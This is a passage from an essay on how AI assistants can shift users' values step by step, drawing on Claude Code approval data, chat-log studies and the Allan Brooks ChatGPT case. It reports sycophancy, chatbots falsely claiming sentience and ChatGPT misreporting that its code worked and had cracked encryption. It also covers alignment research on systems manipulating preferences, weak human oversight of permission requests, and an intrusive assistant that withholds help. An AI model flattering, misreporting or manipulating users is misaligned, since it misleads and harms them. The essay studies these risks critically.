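These users may still have been paying attention. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but people who no longer get permission requests can stop Claude only by interrupting, so a higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they are watching as closely as before. The reasons for interrupting were mostly practical. Users wanted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information in 32% of cases,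 and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Users wanted to change what they had asked for in only 5%.

Part of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who they are. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February 2026 report averaged about five sessions a day. Such people may have been more willing to trust the tool from the start. The original settings also required approval for every action, and some users may have taken a while to find the option they wanted.

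Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who review actions by hand approve 97% of requests for permission. That rate could be reasonable, since most requests are for routine commands. So Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

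The testers' attention also seems to have declined. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. If the people who got through the most requests were also the fastest clickers, some of this drop reflects differences between testers rather than declining attention. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files, because they were working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them.

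Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing most permission requests in its product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, as warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. The low refusal rate helped Anthropic's case, so an independent replication would be useful.

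When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Some of these rejections are probably requests for small changes, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, the difference suggests that people who approve individual steps with little scrutiny will examine a proposal that shows them where the steps lead.

A permission request also differs from a suggestion about a bakery because the user is deciding whether a command may run, usually in the middle of a task they have already chosen. The owner had days to think about the packing bench, and the shop was her own, so her attention probably faded less than the testers' did. The testers' results better fit someone who accepts dozens of small edits to a text in one sitting.

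Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. The check targets actions that are destructive, impossible to undo or aimed outside the user's system, so it would allow a series of harmless steps towards the wrong goal.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

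Samples of ordinary use contain few of the worst cases and little detail about them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is instead based on the complete chat records of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such users. The records contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,000 messages per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a small number of very long ones account for much of the total.

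The team read samples of the records and drew up 28 codes for things that a user or a chatbot might write, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every message against the codes. To test its accuracy, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, and the model agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.57, while the human coders scored 0.61 with one another. The codes involve some judgement, but the model applied them about as consistently as people did.

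More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had at least one marker of sycophancy. When the researchers averaged the rate across participants, so that the heaviest users didn't dominate, it was still above 70%. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as very significant. One message described a remark as the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

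The 80% figure overstates sycophancy in the usual sense, because one of the six markers is summarising what the user has just said, which therapists also do. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who came to no harm, so we don't know how much lower the figure would be in ordinary conversations. The rate of grand claims is harder to explain away, since few users have ideas that deserve such praise in more than a third of replies.

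To find which messages were associated with longer conversations, the researchers estimated how many more messages would follow each one, accounting for how far into the conversation it came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

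Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to write them and to prompt them from the chatbot. There is some evidence that users and chatbots respond to each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards on these subjects may weaken as a conversation gets longer, which would produce the same pattern.

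The coding shows how often something appeared but not how an idea developed over weeks, because the model classified each message using only that message and the three before it. Tracing an idea's development requires following a single case from beginning to end.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, had used ChatGPT for about two years for recipes and advice. On 6 May 2025, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments.

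New York Times reporters obtained the full record of more than 5,000 exchanges. Their article, reprinted as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, reports that Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Brooks in a suit against OpenAI, gives the wording and times of some replies. The table shows five of the times he checked.

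| When | What Brooks asked or reported | ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|---|
| About midnight on the first day | Whether he sounded crazy or delusional | "Not even remotely crazy", with a list of people who changed the world without formal degrees |
| Within about a week | Wanted proof that the theory worked | Reports of successful simulations, including one that supposedly broke standard encryption |
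| 13 May, 2:56 a.m. | Whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop | It wasn't role-playing, he had cracked real encryption keys, and his code would work outside the chat |
| 19 May | His brother thought he was having some kind of mania | He was neither manic nor delusional, and his brother hadn't seen the whole process |
| Shortly before the belief collapsed | Whether the whole thing could be a hallucination | "The work is sound" |

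Brooks doubted the claims, asked for evidence and reported what a sceptical relative had said, as a careful person would. But he mostly checked with ChatGPT, which had made the claims, and it used earlier steps as evidence. On 13 May, it cited the keys it had only pretended to crack as proof that the project was real. On 19 May, it counted his requests for verification and expert opinion among the signs that he wasn't deluded.

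Some of Brooks's checks outside the conversation failed too. His best friend of 20 years looked at a screenshot and replied, "You might be onto something!" With ChatGPT's help, Brooks wrote to security agencies and experts, and one mathematician asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others hadn't replied because his findings were so serious, and later that a national security agency was probably watching him.

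The belief formed faster than the phrase "small steps" suggests. On the first afternoon, ChatGPT called a casual remark of his about physics "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the record for the newspaper, saw this as the turning point. By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, ChatGPT had called one of his ideas revolutionary. The main change over the following weeks was that he acted on the belief more. He paid for a subscription, contacted government agencies, added "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile, and talked about a force-field vest.

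### The same claim without the conversation

Brooks finally described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini rated the chance that they were real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He went back to ChatGPT, which eventually wrote that the story was false. By the night of 24 May, ChatGPT was listing the meals he had skipped and the agencies he had called.

The reporters then tested whether Gemini was simply a better judge than ChatGPT. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and had them write the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, and both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

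Gemini rejected the claim when given the whole story in one message but supported it when brought into the conversation partway through. This was an informal test by journalists, and the two versions of Gemini may have differed. But the result fits the experiments by Jain, Geng and their colleagues, in which earlier text changed a model's answers. It also resembles the self-torturer's way out, since Brooks saw his mistake when Gemini assessed the entire claim at once.

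This suggests that a person who wants to check a long project with an assistant should start a new conversation, with no memory of the old ones, and describe the project's current state and original purpose. This worked for Brooks partly because his claim was almost certainly false even when judged by itself. A new assistant told about a profitable delivery kitchen would see nothing wrong unless the owner mentioned her neighbours.

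### What the cases can't settle

Moore and colleagues chose people because they had come to harm, and journalists wrote about Brooks for the same reason, so these cases can't show how often long conversations end this way. Moore and colleagues also left out records with no sign of delusion, which is why all 19 users showed such signs. Many other people may have asked a chatbot about a theory of their own, received the same praise and soon lost interest, but nobody would have collected their records.

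The causes are also hard to separate. Brooks used cannabis regularly, and used more as the stress grew. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the record for the New York Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist told the newspaper that he didn't think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had smoked cannabis for decades and used ChatGPT for two years without anything like this happening, so the conversation probably played a large part. But a single case can't show what would have happened without it.

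His lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. OpenAI called the situations in this and related suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Fortune (2025). The company has also changed its training to reduce sycophancy. About 81% of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, the model whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew. They also found sycophancy and delusions in the smaller number of chats with GPT-5.

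At the end of May, Brooks rejected where the conversation had led him, writing to ChatGPT, "You have truly failed in your purpose." But he hadn't made informed choices along the way. ChatGPT told him that programs had worked when they hadn't, and that it could work on the problem while he slept, which it couldn't. Someone who accepts a step because of a false report has been misled about that step, so the harm doesn't depend on individually good steps adding up to a bad result. Many of the 19 users were also misled, by chatbots that claimed feelings or powers they didn't have.

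The people who sent Claude's messages to partners and relatives are more like the bakery owner. They could read every word before sending it, but an honest message may still not be what its sender would have said. No published record yet follows such people long enough to show whether sending a hundred messages, each of which they were happy with, left them in a relationship they didn't want.

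## Whose judgement decides that a person has gone wrong

Suppose a researcher followed the bakery owner for nine months and kept a full record. At the end, the owner says she is happy with the delivery kitchen she now runs. But in the shop's first week she wrote to a friend that she wanted to know her neighbours, and she would have hated the delivery kitchen then. Whether the thirty suggestions led her astray seems to depend on whether the researcher goes by her judgement at the start or at the end.

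Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a sharper conflict of this kind. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

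Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly feel bound to the young man she married. He contrasts her case with that of a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse him because addiction clouds judgement, but the landowner is thinking clearly. Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can refuse her husband's later request only if she regards the young man and the middle-aged man as, in some sense, different selves.

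But that creates a new problem, as Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians*. If the young man and the landowner are different selves, the young man was giving away land that somebody else would inherit, and people can't normally bind others by their own promises. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound either. If he and the landowner are the same man, he may change his mind. The young man's claim is therefore weak either way, though his ideals may still have been the better ones.

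### Five people one could ask

A person's earlier self is a good judge of whether they have gone wrong when they have given up an ambition under pressure. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT and took a computing job in Silicon Valley. He was dissatisfied, thought an MBA might help, and ended up on Wall Street. Each move was a sensible response to the one before. One day he realised that if he carried on, he would be close to death without ever having gone to clown school, so he quit and enrolled. The teenager had been right about what he wanted. But an earlier self is a bad judge when someone has come to value what they once looked down on. Callard mentions people fiercely attached to their independence who become wonderful parents, which their younger selves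 might well have called a defeat.

The present self is a better judge of ordinary changes of mind. A medical student who finds that she hates hospitals should be able to leave, even if she told her parents at seventeen that she wanted to be a doctor. The present self is less reliable when the person is addicted. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the unwilling addict, who rejects his own craving, from the willing addict, who approves of it and would say that nothing is wrong.

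Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a way the present self can fail without a drug. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, because people stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. If the bakery owner stopped caring about customers at tables after the tables had gone, her approval of the kitchen is partly a result of losing them. One sign of whether she adapted or learned is how she would respond if a neighbour offered her a furnished front room, rent-free, with someone to serve in it. If she would eagerly accept, she had only adapted, but if she has tried both kinds of shop and would still refuse, she has probably learned something about herself. Adapting can also be good for a person, as when a runner who loses a leg stops longing for marathons.

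Someone could also wait some years and ask the person's later self. This works well for a recovered addict, who has known both lives and is glad that his friends hid the bottles. But a religious convert approves of his new life by the standards that came with it, and so does a man drawn into a cult, so we can't tell from their approval which of them went wrong.

In the best-known illustration, from L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), all your friends have become vampires. They say that life now has a meaning it never had before, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand until you become one too. Paul finds it suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires and you have those of a human.

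Comparing a person with who they would have become without the assistant helps to decide what the assistant is responsible for. If the medical student would have left in her second year anyway, a chatbot that helped her write the letter didn't lead her to leave. But an addict who recovered only because of a counselling program would still be drinking without it, and it would be absurd to make that man the standard for judging his recovery. Nobody can interview this unaided self either. At most, the comparison shows that an assistant made a difference, and someone still has to judge whether the difference was good.

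The last candidate is the person's earlier self, shown the whole path in advance. This is the natural judge for the self-torturer, who would refuse the deal on the first day if he saw himself at setting 1,000. It would also suit the people whose romantic messages Claude wrote. Many might have accepted help with one message but refused if they had seen all hundred in a row.

Judging by a preview fails for what Paul calls transformative experiences, which teach people what they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child. A film of the next ten years would show the interrupted sleep but not what it is like to love that particular child. An atheist watching a film of himself at prayer would have the same difficulty. The preview could also change the viewer, so he would no longer be quite the person whose verdict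 we wanted.

Critics think Paul overstates our ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies, including that people can learn a good deal about parenthood by raising a much younger sibling. Her argument is also weaker when applied to ordinary projects, since the bakery owner, for example, could have spent a morning in somebody else's delivery kitchen.

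The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that when a person's selves disagree, we give a weight to each past, present and future self and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose the owner's first self would give the old bakery 9 out of 10 and the kitchen 3, while her present self gives the bakery 5 and the kitchen 8. With equal weights, the bakery wins by 14 to 11. If the present self counts twice as much, they tie at 19, and with any more weight on the present self, the kitchen wins. The result therefore depends on the weights, and the method also assumes that both selves score on the same scale. Paul also objects that it treats a person's future selves like a group of strangers whose interests need balancing.

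### Changes a person works towards

Callard's own subject is aspiration, the process of trying to acquire a value one doesn't yet have. Someone who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, and not just to get the credit, can't fully say what is good about the music. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they make partial sense to her now and will make full sense only to the person she is trying to become. For this kind of change, Callard argues, the later self has authority over the earlier one, so the student measures her progress by the standards of the listener she hopes to be.

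Callard adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed. If they don't follow, the change came from luck or from outside, and she didn't make it. Callard replies that people can work towards values they only partly grasp. She uses the image of a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea, one plank at a time. The crew could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship without coming ashore, though people often assume that such a boat has to remain the same boat.

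The bakery also changed piece by piece, and on Callard's view neither the size of the change nor the owner's reliance on help counts against it. Aspirants depend heavily on teachers, mentors and friends. The test is whether the helpers assist the person's own effort or replace it. The owner worked hard, but on fixing slow mornings and muddled orders. She never set out to become someone who cares more about routes than regulars. If she has become that person, it happened to her much as an inheritance might, and her approval now doesn't have the authority of an aspirant's.

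Many good changes are accidental, so this doesn't show that the kitchen was a mistake. The baker who discovers after two hundred mornings that she prefers spreadsheets wasn't aspiring to anything. People can also aspire to something worthless. Callard's account is most useful for explaining why some people who reject their former standards haven't lost their way.

### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

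An assistant that advises people by their own values has to take a position on this question, even if its developers never think about it. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personalised advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values its user began with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values the user holds now. An advisor that only drops anchor will resist real growth, and one that only chases the horizon will go along with every lapse and whim.

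Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered. The advisor points to the vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The advisor's models were wrong, and the user never held that value.
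- The models were right, but the user's values have really changed.
- The user still holds the value and is denying it, through weakness of will or poor self-knowledge.

"I never believed that" suggests that the advisor's model of the user's values was faulty, while "I no longer believe that" suggests that the values really changed. But a user making excuses could say either. Lang therefore proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. The advisor might ask how the user felt when they heard the advice, or whether they had met equally demanding ideals before. If the user felt they had betrayed themselves, that is some evidence of weakness of will, whereas feeling distant from the old ideal is some evidence of real change. The advisor can't veto anything, but it doesn't update its model of the user's values without support. It asks for more justification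 when a change is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated than when it is small and clearly motivated.

This is sensible for the vegetarian, who disowns an ideal in the middle of a conversation, but it works much less well for slow change. Suppose the bakery owner's advisor scores how much she cares about knowing her neighbours, starting at 90 out of 100, and asks for extra justification whenever the score drops by more than 10 at once. If the score falls by 2 with each of thirty suggestions, it ends at 30 and the advisor never asks. Each small revision also has a clear motive, because deliveries really were going well.

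Lang knows that values can shift "by degrees", unnoticed until some event reveals the change. But his procedure mostly starts from a disagreement between the user and the advisor's models. If the advisor updates its models a little after every conversation, it compares the user with how she was last time, much as the self-torturer compares each setting with the one before. It will then describe her much as she would describe herself, and there will be nothing to disagree about.

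The obvious fix is to compare the current score with the first one as well, so that a person has to explain a total fall of 60 even if no single fall needed explaining. The overall change would then at least be discussed. But this makes the first score a permanent standard, and a person who has grown steadily for years would have to keep justifying how far she has moved from her first answers.

The clue of whether a person says "never" or "no longer" also relies on her memory. Goethals and Reckman's students sincerely misremembered their old views on busing, so they would have told the advisor that its models had been wrong all along. The three explanations also leave out what caused a change. Lang separately discusses the risk that users accept an advisor's description of them as authoritative and then change to fit it. A value that changed in this way would pass as a real change, and the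 user could defend it with good reasons, some of which the advisor had given her.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking people how they want to change. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference, such as wishing you didn't enjoy a film that is a guilty pleasure. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also care about how their preferences change, and most would rather change through their own study than through someone else's manipulation.

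Ashton and Franklin therefore criticise the penalty on shifts that a random feed wouldn't have caused, because it can't distinguish shifts a user welcomes from those they would resent. They argue that a system must take into account how the person wanted their tastes to change, if at all, as well as what caused a shift. Ideally, it would predict how a recommendation might change someone and ask permission first, a little like the way film ratings warn viewers before they watch.

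This helps with several hard cases. The unwilling addict wants to lose his craving and the young Russian wants to keep his ideals, and both could say so in advance. The bakery owner might have said in her first week that she would like to become better with money but would hate to stop wanting company. Such a statement is more useful than a list of her first aims because it leaves room for her to learn.

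Meta-preferences are probably more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin accept that a system could shift a person's meta-preferences first and then change their other preferences with their permission. They don't know how easy that would be. By middle age, the landowner has lost both his ideals and his wish to keep them, so asking about his meta-preferences still requires choosing between the younger man and the middle-aged one.

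### Eight goals for a system, and what is wrong with each

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the question in mathematical form. In the standard model, a system in situation s takes action a, which leads to situation s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. The model assumes that the person's standard for giving rewards stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it vary, writing the reward as

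R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ. Before anyone can add up the rewards, they have to choose which θ scores each step.

In one example, the system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Suppose each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. The total is then zero after two exposures and 100 after three. A system that looks more than two steps ahead does best by converting him, although before the first exposure he would have wanted it never to show him such things.

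The second example adapts one of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life, and each further step scores −10 by his new preferences. A system that goes by his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he would perhaps have been better off leaving the ambition abandoned.

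Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that developers might give a system.

| Goal | Who scores each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Derek becomes a miserable poet, and someone who starts with bad preferences stays stuck with them |
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | The system converts Bob because he will enjoy it later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step |
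| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on that, and it still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no regard for the future | The system may still offer clickbait, and it is less capable |
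| Privileged reward | One version of the person that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose that version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often the system can only do nothing |

The last goal is the paper's own proposal. A system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would do at least as well, by that version's own preferences, as if the system had done nothing. Among the courses of action that pass this test, the system chooses one where any alternative that is better for some versions is worse for others. In Bob's case, no action passes. Showing him conspiracy theories fails by his original preferences, and showing him fewer than he would see if the system did nothing fails by the preferences of the conspiracy theorist he could become.

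None of the goals in the table works well. If a goal gives some versions of a person no say, a system can sacrifice those versions to satisfy the others. If it gives every version a veto, or forbids influence altogether, it rules out most of the useful things a system could do. A therapist or a teacher would fail such a test too, since much of their work is changing people.

The scores can't determine whether a person has gone wrong either. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a boy hates for a week and then loves, and keep every score the same, the influence looks kind. Carroll and colleagues note that such a substitution can reverse our intuitions without changing the mathematics. Their examples are deliberately small and prove only that each goal can fail, not how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another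 acceptably without a general theory of changing selves.

The unanimity test does less badly for the bakery than for Bob. The woman who opened the shop and the woman who runs the kitchen would probably have been glad of an online menu, but they disagree about the packing bench. Using the test to allow the menu and block the bench would at least have singled out the step worth arguing about, although only the whole series made that step look natural.

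### Whether consent to each step is enough

One can argue that we should stop looking for a judge. At each step, only one of these five people exists. The earlier self is gone, the later self doesn't exist yet, and the other two never existed. These four can't speak for themselves, so overruling the present self on their behalf means obeying whoever claims to know what they would say. On this view, if the bakery owner understood each suggestion, was free to refuse it and said yes, she received all the respect she was owed. A company would show her less respect if it decided for her that she had "really" wanted tables.

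Two views support this. Parfit reports a common belief that a person of sound mind can always waive a commitment. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we have a duty not to interfere when others choose to undergo a transformative experience and discover who they will become. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a later self has a "right to an open present", in which she may follow her own principles even if an earlier self held different ones.

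Much of ordinary life depends on step-by-step consent, and love is one example. Two people smile at each other, have coffee, then have dinner. No single step transforms them, but after some decades both have become people they couldn't have imagined. Neither agreed to that at the start, yet nobody thinks they were wronged. Small steps may even be the most respectful way to make a large change. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended easing into big decisions, for example by living together before marrying, because people can still back out.

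Defenders of this view don't have to excuse everything. Allan Brooks agreed on the basis of false reports, and a man desperate for a cigarette isn't thinking clearly when he chooses, so neither gave the kind of consent that counts. The owner can't easily get her tables back, but that isn't a strong objection, because she knew it when she sold them.

A better objection is that she agreed to a packing bench, but nobody asked whether she agreed to stop caring about her neighbours. Ashton and Franklin would say she should have had a say in that too. The defender can answer that books, friends and cities also change what people care about, and nobody asks for consent to those changes. If advice were legitimate only when the advisor had permission for every effect on a person's values, hardly any advice would be legitimate.

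That answer seems right about what others may do to her. It gives her the final decision and rules out an assistant that withholds a good delivery plan to protect the person she was when she opened the shop. But a person can make every decision herself, be wronged by no one, and still end up with a life that is bad for her by values she holds today. The banker had agreed to MIT, the MBA and Wall Street. A friend who remembered about clown school but never mentioned it would have respected all those choices without helping him much.

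Mentioning it would not have overruled anything. In the same way, someone could show the bakery owner the email from her first week and ask what she makes of it. She might want the tables back, or she might say that she was lonely that spring and isn't now. Either way the decision is hers, and she makes it with the email in mind, which she didn't need to do when she accepted each of the thirty suggestions.

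## Safeguards an assistant and its developers could apply

The owner can weigh the email from her first week only if someone keeps it and notices when it matters. Developers could build an assistant that does both and helps her in several other ways to judge the whole series of suggestions she has accepted. Most of the evidence for these measures is indirect because it comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

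### Recording the first aims

The assistant could ask early on what the shop is for, save the owner's answer in her own words with the date, and compare her current plans with it now and then. This would help because people tend to compare each step only with the one before and to misremember what they used to want. The students in Goethals and Reckman's study sincerely misreported their old views on busing, but they would have seen the error if they had looked at their original questionnaires.

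The comparison has to be with the first answer. The thesis writer's corrections did much less to stop the drift once she based them on her changing sense of her own style. An assistant that rewrites its note of the owner's aims after every conversation would have the same weakness. Reminders may also have only a modest effect, as they did on a simulated user in tests by Dongre and colleagues.

The main drawback of asking people about their goals is that some of the questions will be pointless. Someone who wants to know how long to bake a custard tart shouldn't have to explain her goals first. The assistant could wait until a person has returned to the same project several times, but by then its own suggestions may have affected the answer. If it asked the owner in the third month, for example, she might say she wants more orders partly because of what it had suggested.

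Comparing too often is also wasteful. Suppose the thesis writer wants to know when her text has moved more than two points from where it started. With the same bias and random variation as before, the chance that it has moved that far is as follows.

| Accepted edits | Chance that the text has moved more than two points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 93% |

A notice after every ten edits would show almost no change at first, and a writer might stop reading the notices before one mattered. The software could instead compare her current style with her old one in the background and notify her only when the difference is large. She doesn't need to know whether bias or chance caused the change, since she may want her old style back either way.

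### Showing the total change

Editing software usually marks the latest change. It could also show the first draft beside the current one. The writer who had accepted 200 edits came to prefer her original by comparing the two. For the bakery, a few figures would be enough, such as the share of sales delivered, the number of seats and the hours the counter is open. These would give the owner the distant comparison that White thinks the self-torturer should have made.

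The best support comes from Claude Code, whose users reject plans for a whole task far more often than single actions. But those users see the plan before the work begins, whereas the owner would see her total after paying for the changes, when she might be inclined to defend them. The choice of figures also matters, because seats and counter hours make the delivery kitchen look like a loss, while revenue and unsold bread make it look like a success.

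### Asking someone who hasn't followed the conversation

A fresh copy of the model could be given a short description of the current plan and asked whether it seems sensible. This is better than having the assistant ask itself whether a newcomer would find the plan sensible, because the assistant would still have the whole conversation in its input, which might sway its answer. When Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT a similar question, it told him that the work was sound. A check like this with Gemini worked for him, though his is only one case.

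Even a fresh copy of the assistant may be sycophantic, as the models that Jain and colleagues tested often were without any context. To reduce this, the owner could describe her business as a stranger's, or describe the bakery and the kitchen without saying which came first. She should also write the description herself, because a summary by the old assistant may carry its slant into the new conversation.

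She loses useful context. The new copy has no record that the office block has emptied or that nobody came to the bread class she tried, so it may recommend things that have already failed, and she has to spend time explaining.

### Offering other directions, including back

When each suggestion builds on the last, a person may never see the options that an earlier step hid. An assistant could occasionally offer two or three options that lead in different directions, including a return to an earlier arrangement. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the first video clearly affected moderate viewers' later choices when the recommendations were slanted, but not when they were balanced. A mixed set of options may therefore weaken path dependence, although the study tested video choices, not decisions about running a shop.

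If the assistant offers the owner plan A again alongside plan D, she returns to A instead of accepting D, which is worse on every count. But she still accepts any plan that scores better on two of the three counts, so if the assistant keeps proposing plans, she can go from A to B to C and back to A indefinitely, paying for new furniture each time around. Offering the earlier plan again prevents the decline, but to avoid the cycle she also needs a rule that accounts for how much she gains and loses.

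Three options at each of thirty steps would also give her ninety proposals to read. The extra options help only if she might choose them. An assistant that recommends a packing bench and adds two weak alternatives makes the bench look better. It makes more sense to offer several options only for decisions that rule out later choices, such as removing the tables.

### Steps that are hard to undo

Some steps can be made easier to reverse. The owner might store her tables for three months instead of selling them. Suppose she could sell them for $600, a new set would cost $2,000, and storage for the three months costs $150. If p is the chance that she will want them back, storing them is cheaper when

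p × ($2,000 − $600) > $150

or when p is more than about 11%. The same goes for renting a bench before buying one, or signing up with a delivery service by the month.

A trial protects her only if she compares the result with the original shop when it ends. If she asks each month whether to carry on for one more, she is again judging one small step at a time, as with the dial. She could set the date and the question in advance, for example whether on 1 October she would rather have the tables or the bench. Ending the trial can't restore everything, since some regulars may have found another place for coffee. A half-hearted trial may also fail where a full commitment would have worked.

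For steps that remain hard to reverse, an assistant can ask the person to think more before acting. People don't seem to become cautious enough on their own, since most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues reported following even high-stakes advice. The assistant might suggest waiting a week, writing down what would count as a bad outcome, or talking to a customer.

Asking "are you sure?" is unlikely to work, since few of the professional testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. A pause has a better chance if it is rare. The bakery's assistant would probably pause only twice in nine months, before the tables were removed and before the counter closed on weekdays. Even a rare pause can cost money, and pauses would miss a series made up entirely of small steps. None of the thesis writer's edits would trigger a pause, so her assistant would also need a limit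 on the total change.

### The twentieth suggestion

By the sixth month, the bakery owner has accepted nineteen suggestions. She writes that bags of bread are all over the tables again and asks where to put them.

In a helpful version, the assistant answers that a packing bench by the window would hold about forty bags but leave no room for the tables. It adds, "In your first week you told me you opened the shop to get to know your neighbours. Deliveries are now about 70% of sales, and the bench would take out the last seats. A tall rack by the back door would hold twenty-five bags and leave you two tables. Do you still want the seats?" She replies that the rent is due and she needs the bench, but she'd like to try it for a month first. The assistant tells her what size bench to rent, suggests keeping the tables in her sister's garage for the month, and doesn't bring up the neighbours again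 that week.

In an intrusive version, the assistant says, "Before I can help with that, I'm concerned that you're drifting away from your values. You told me that community matters most to you. Is this really who you want to be?" The user replies that she just needs somewhere to put the bread. The assistant says it hears some avoidance in that and asks her to rate, from 1 to 10, how connected she feels to her street. When she asks about napkins the next day, it asks her again.

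Both versions use the same saved remark. In the helpful one, she gets her answer immediately, along with a reminder relevant to the decision she is making and an alternative she could choose. In the intrusive one, she has to explain herself before she gets the answer. It also treats her remark about neighbours as a claim about what matters most to her, which she never made. She will probably learn to type "10" without reading the question.

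Even the helpful version could be wrong. If her mother is ill and she moved to deliveries so that she could leave at noon, a remark about neighbours may hurt. The assistant can't rule this out, which is a good reason to keep the reminder short and let her drop the subject.

### Habits for the person using the assistant

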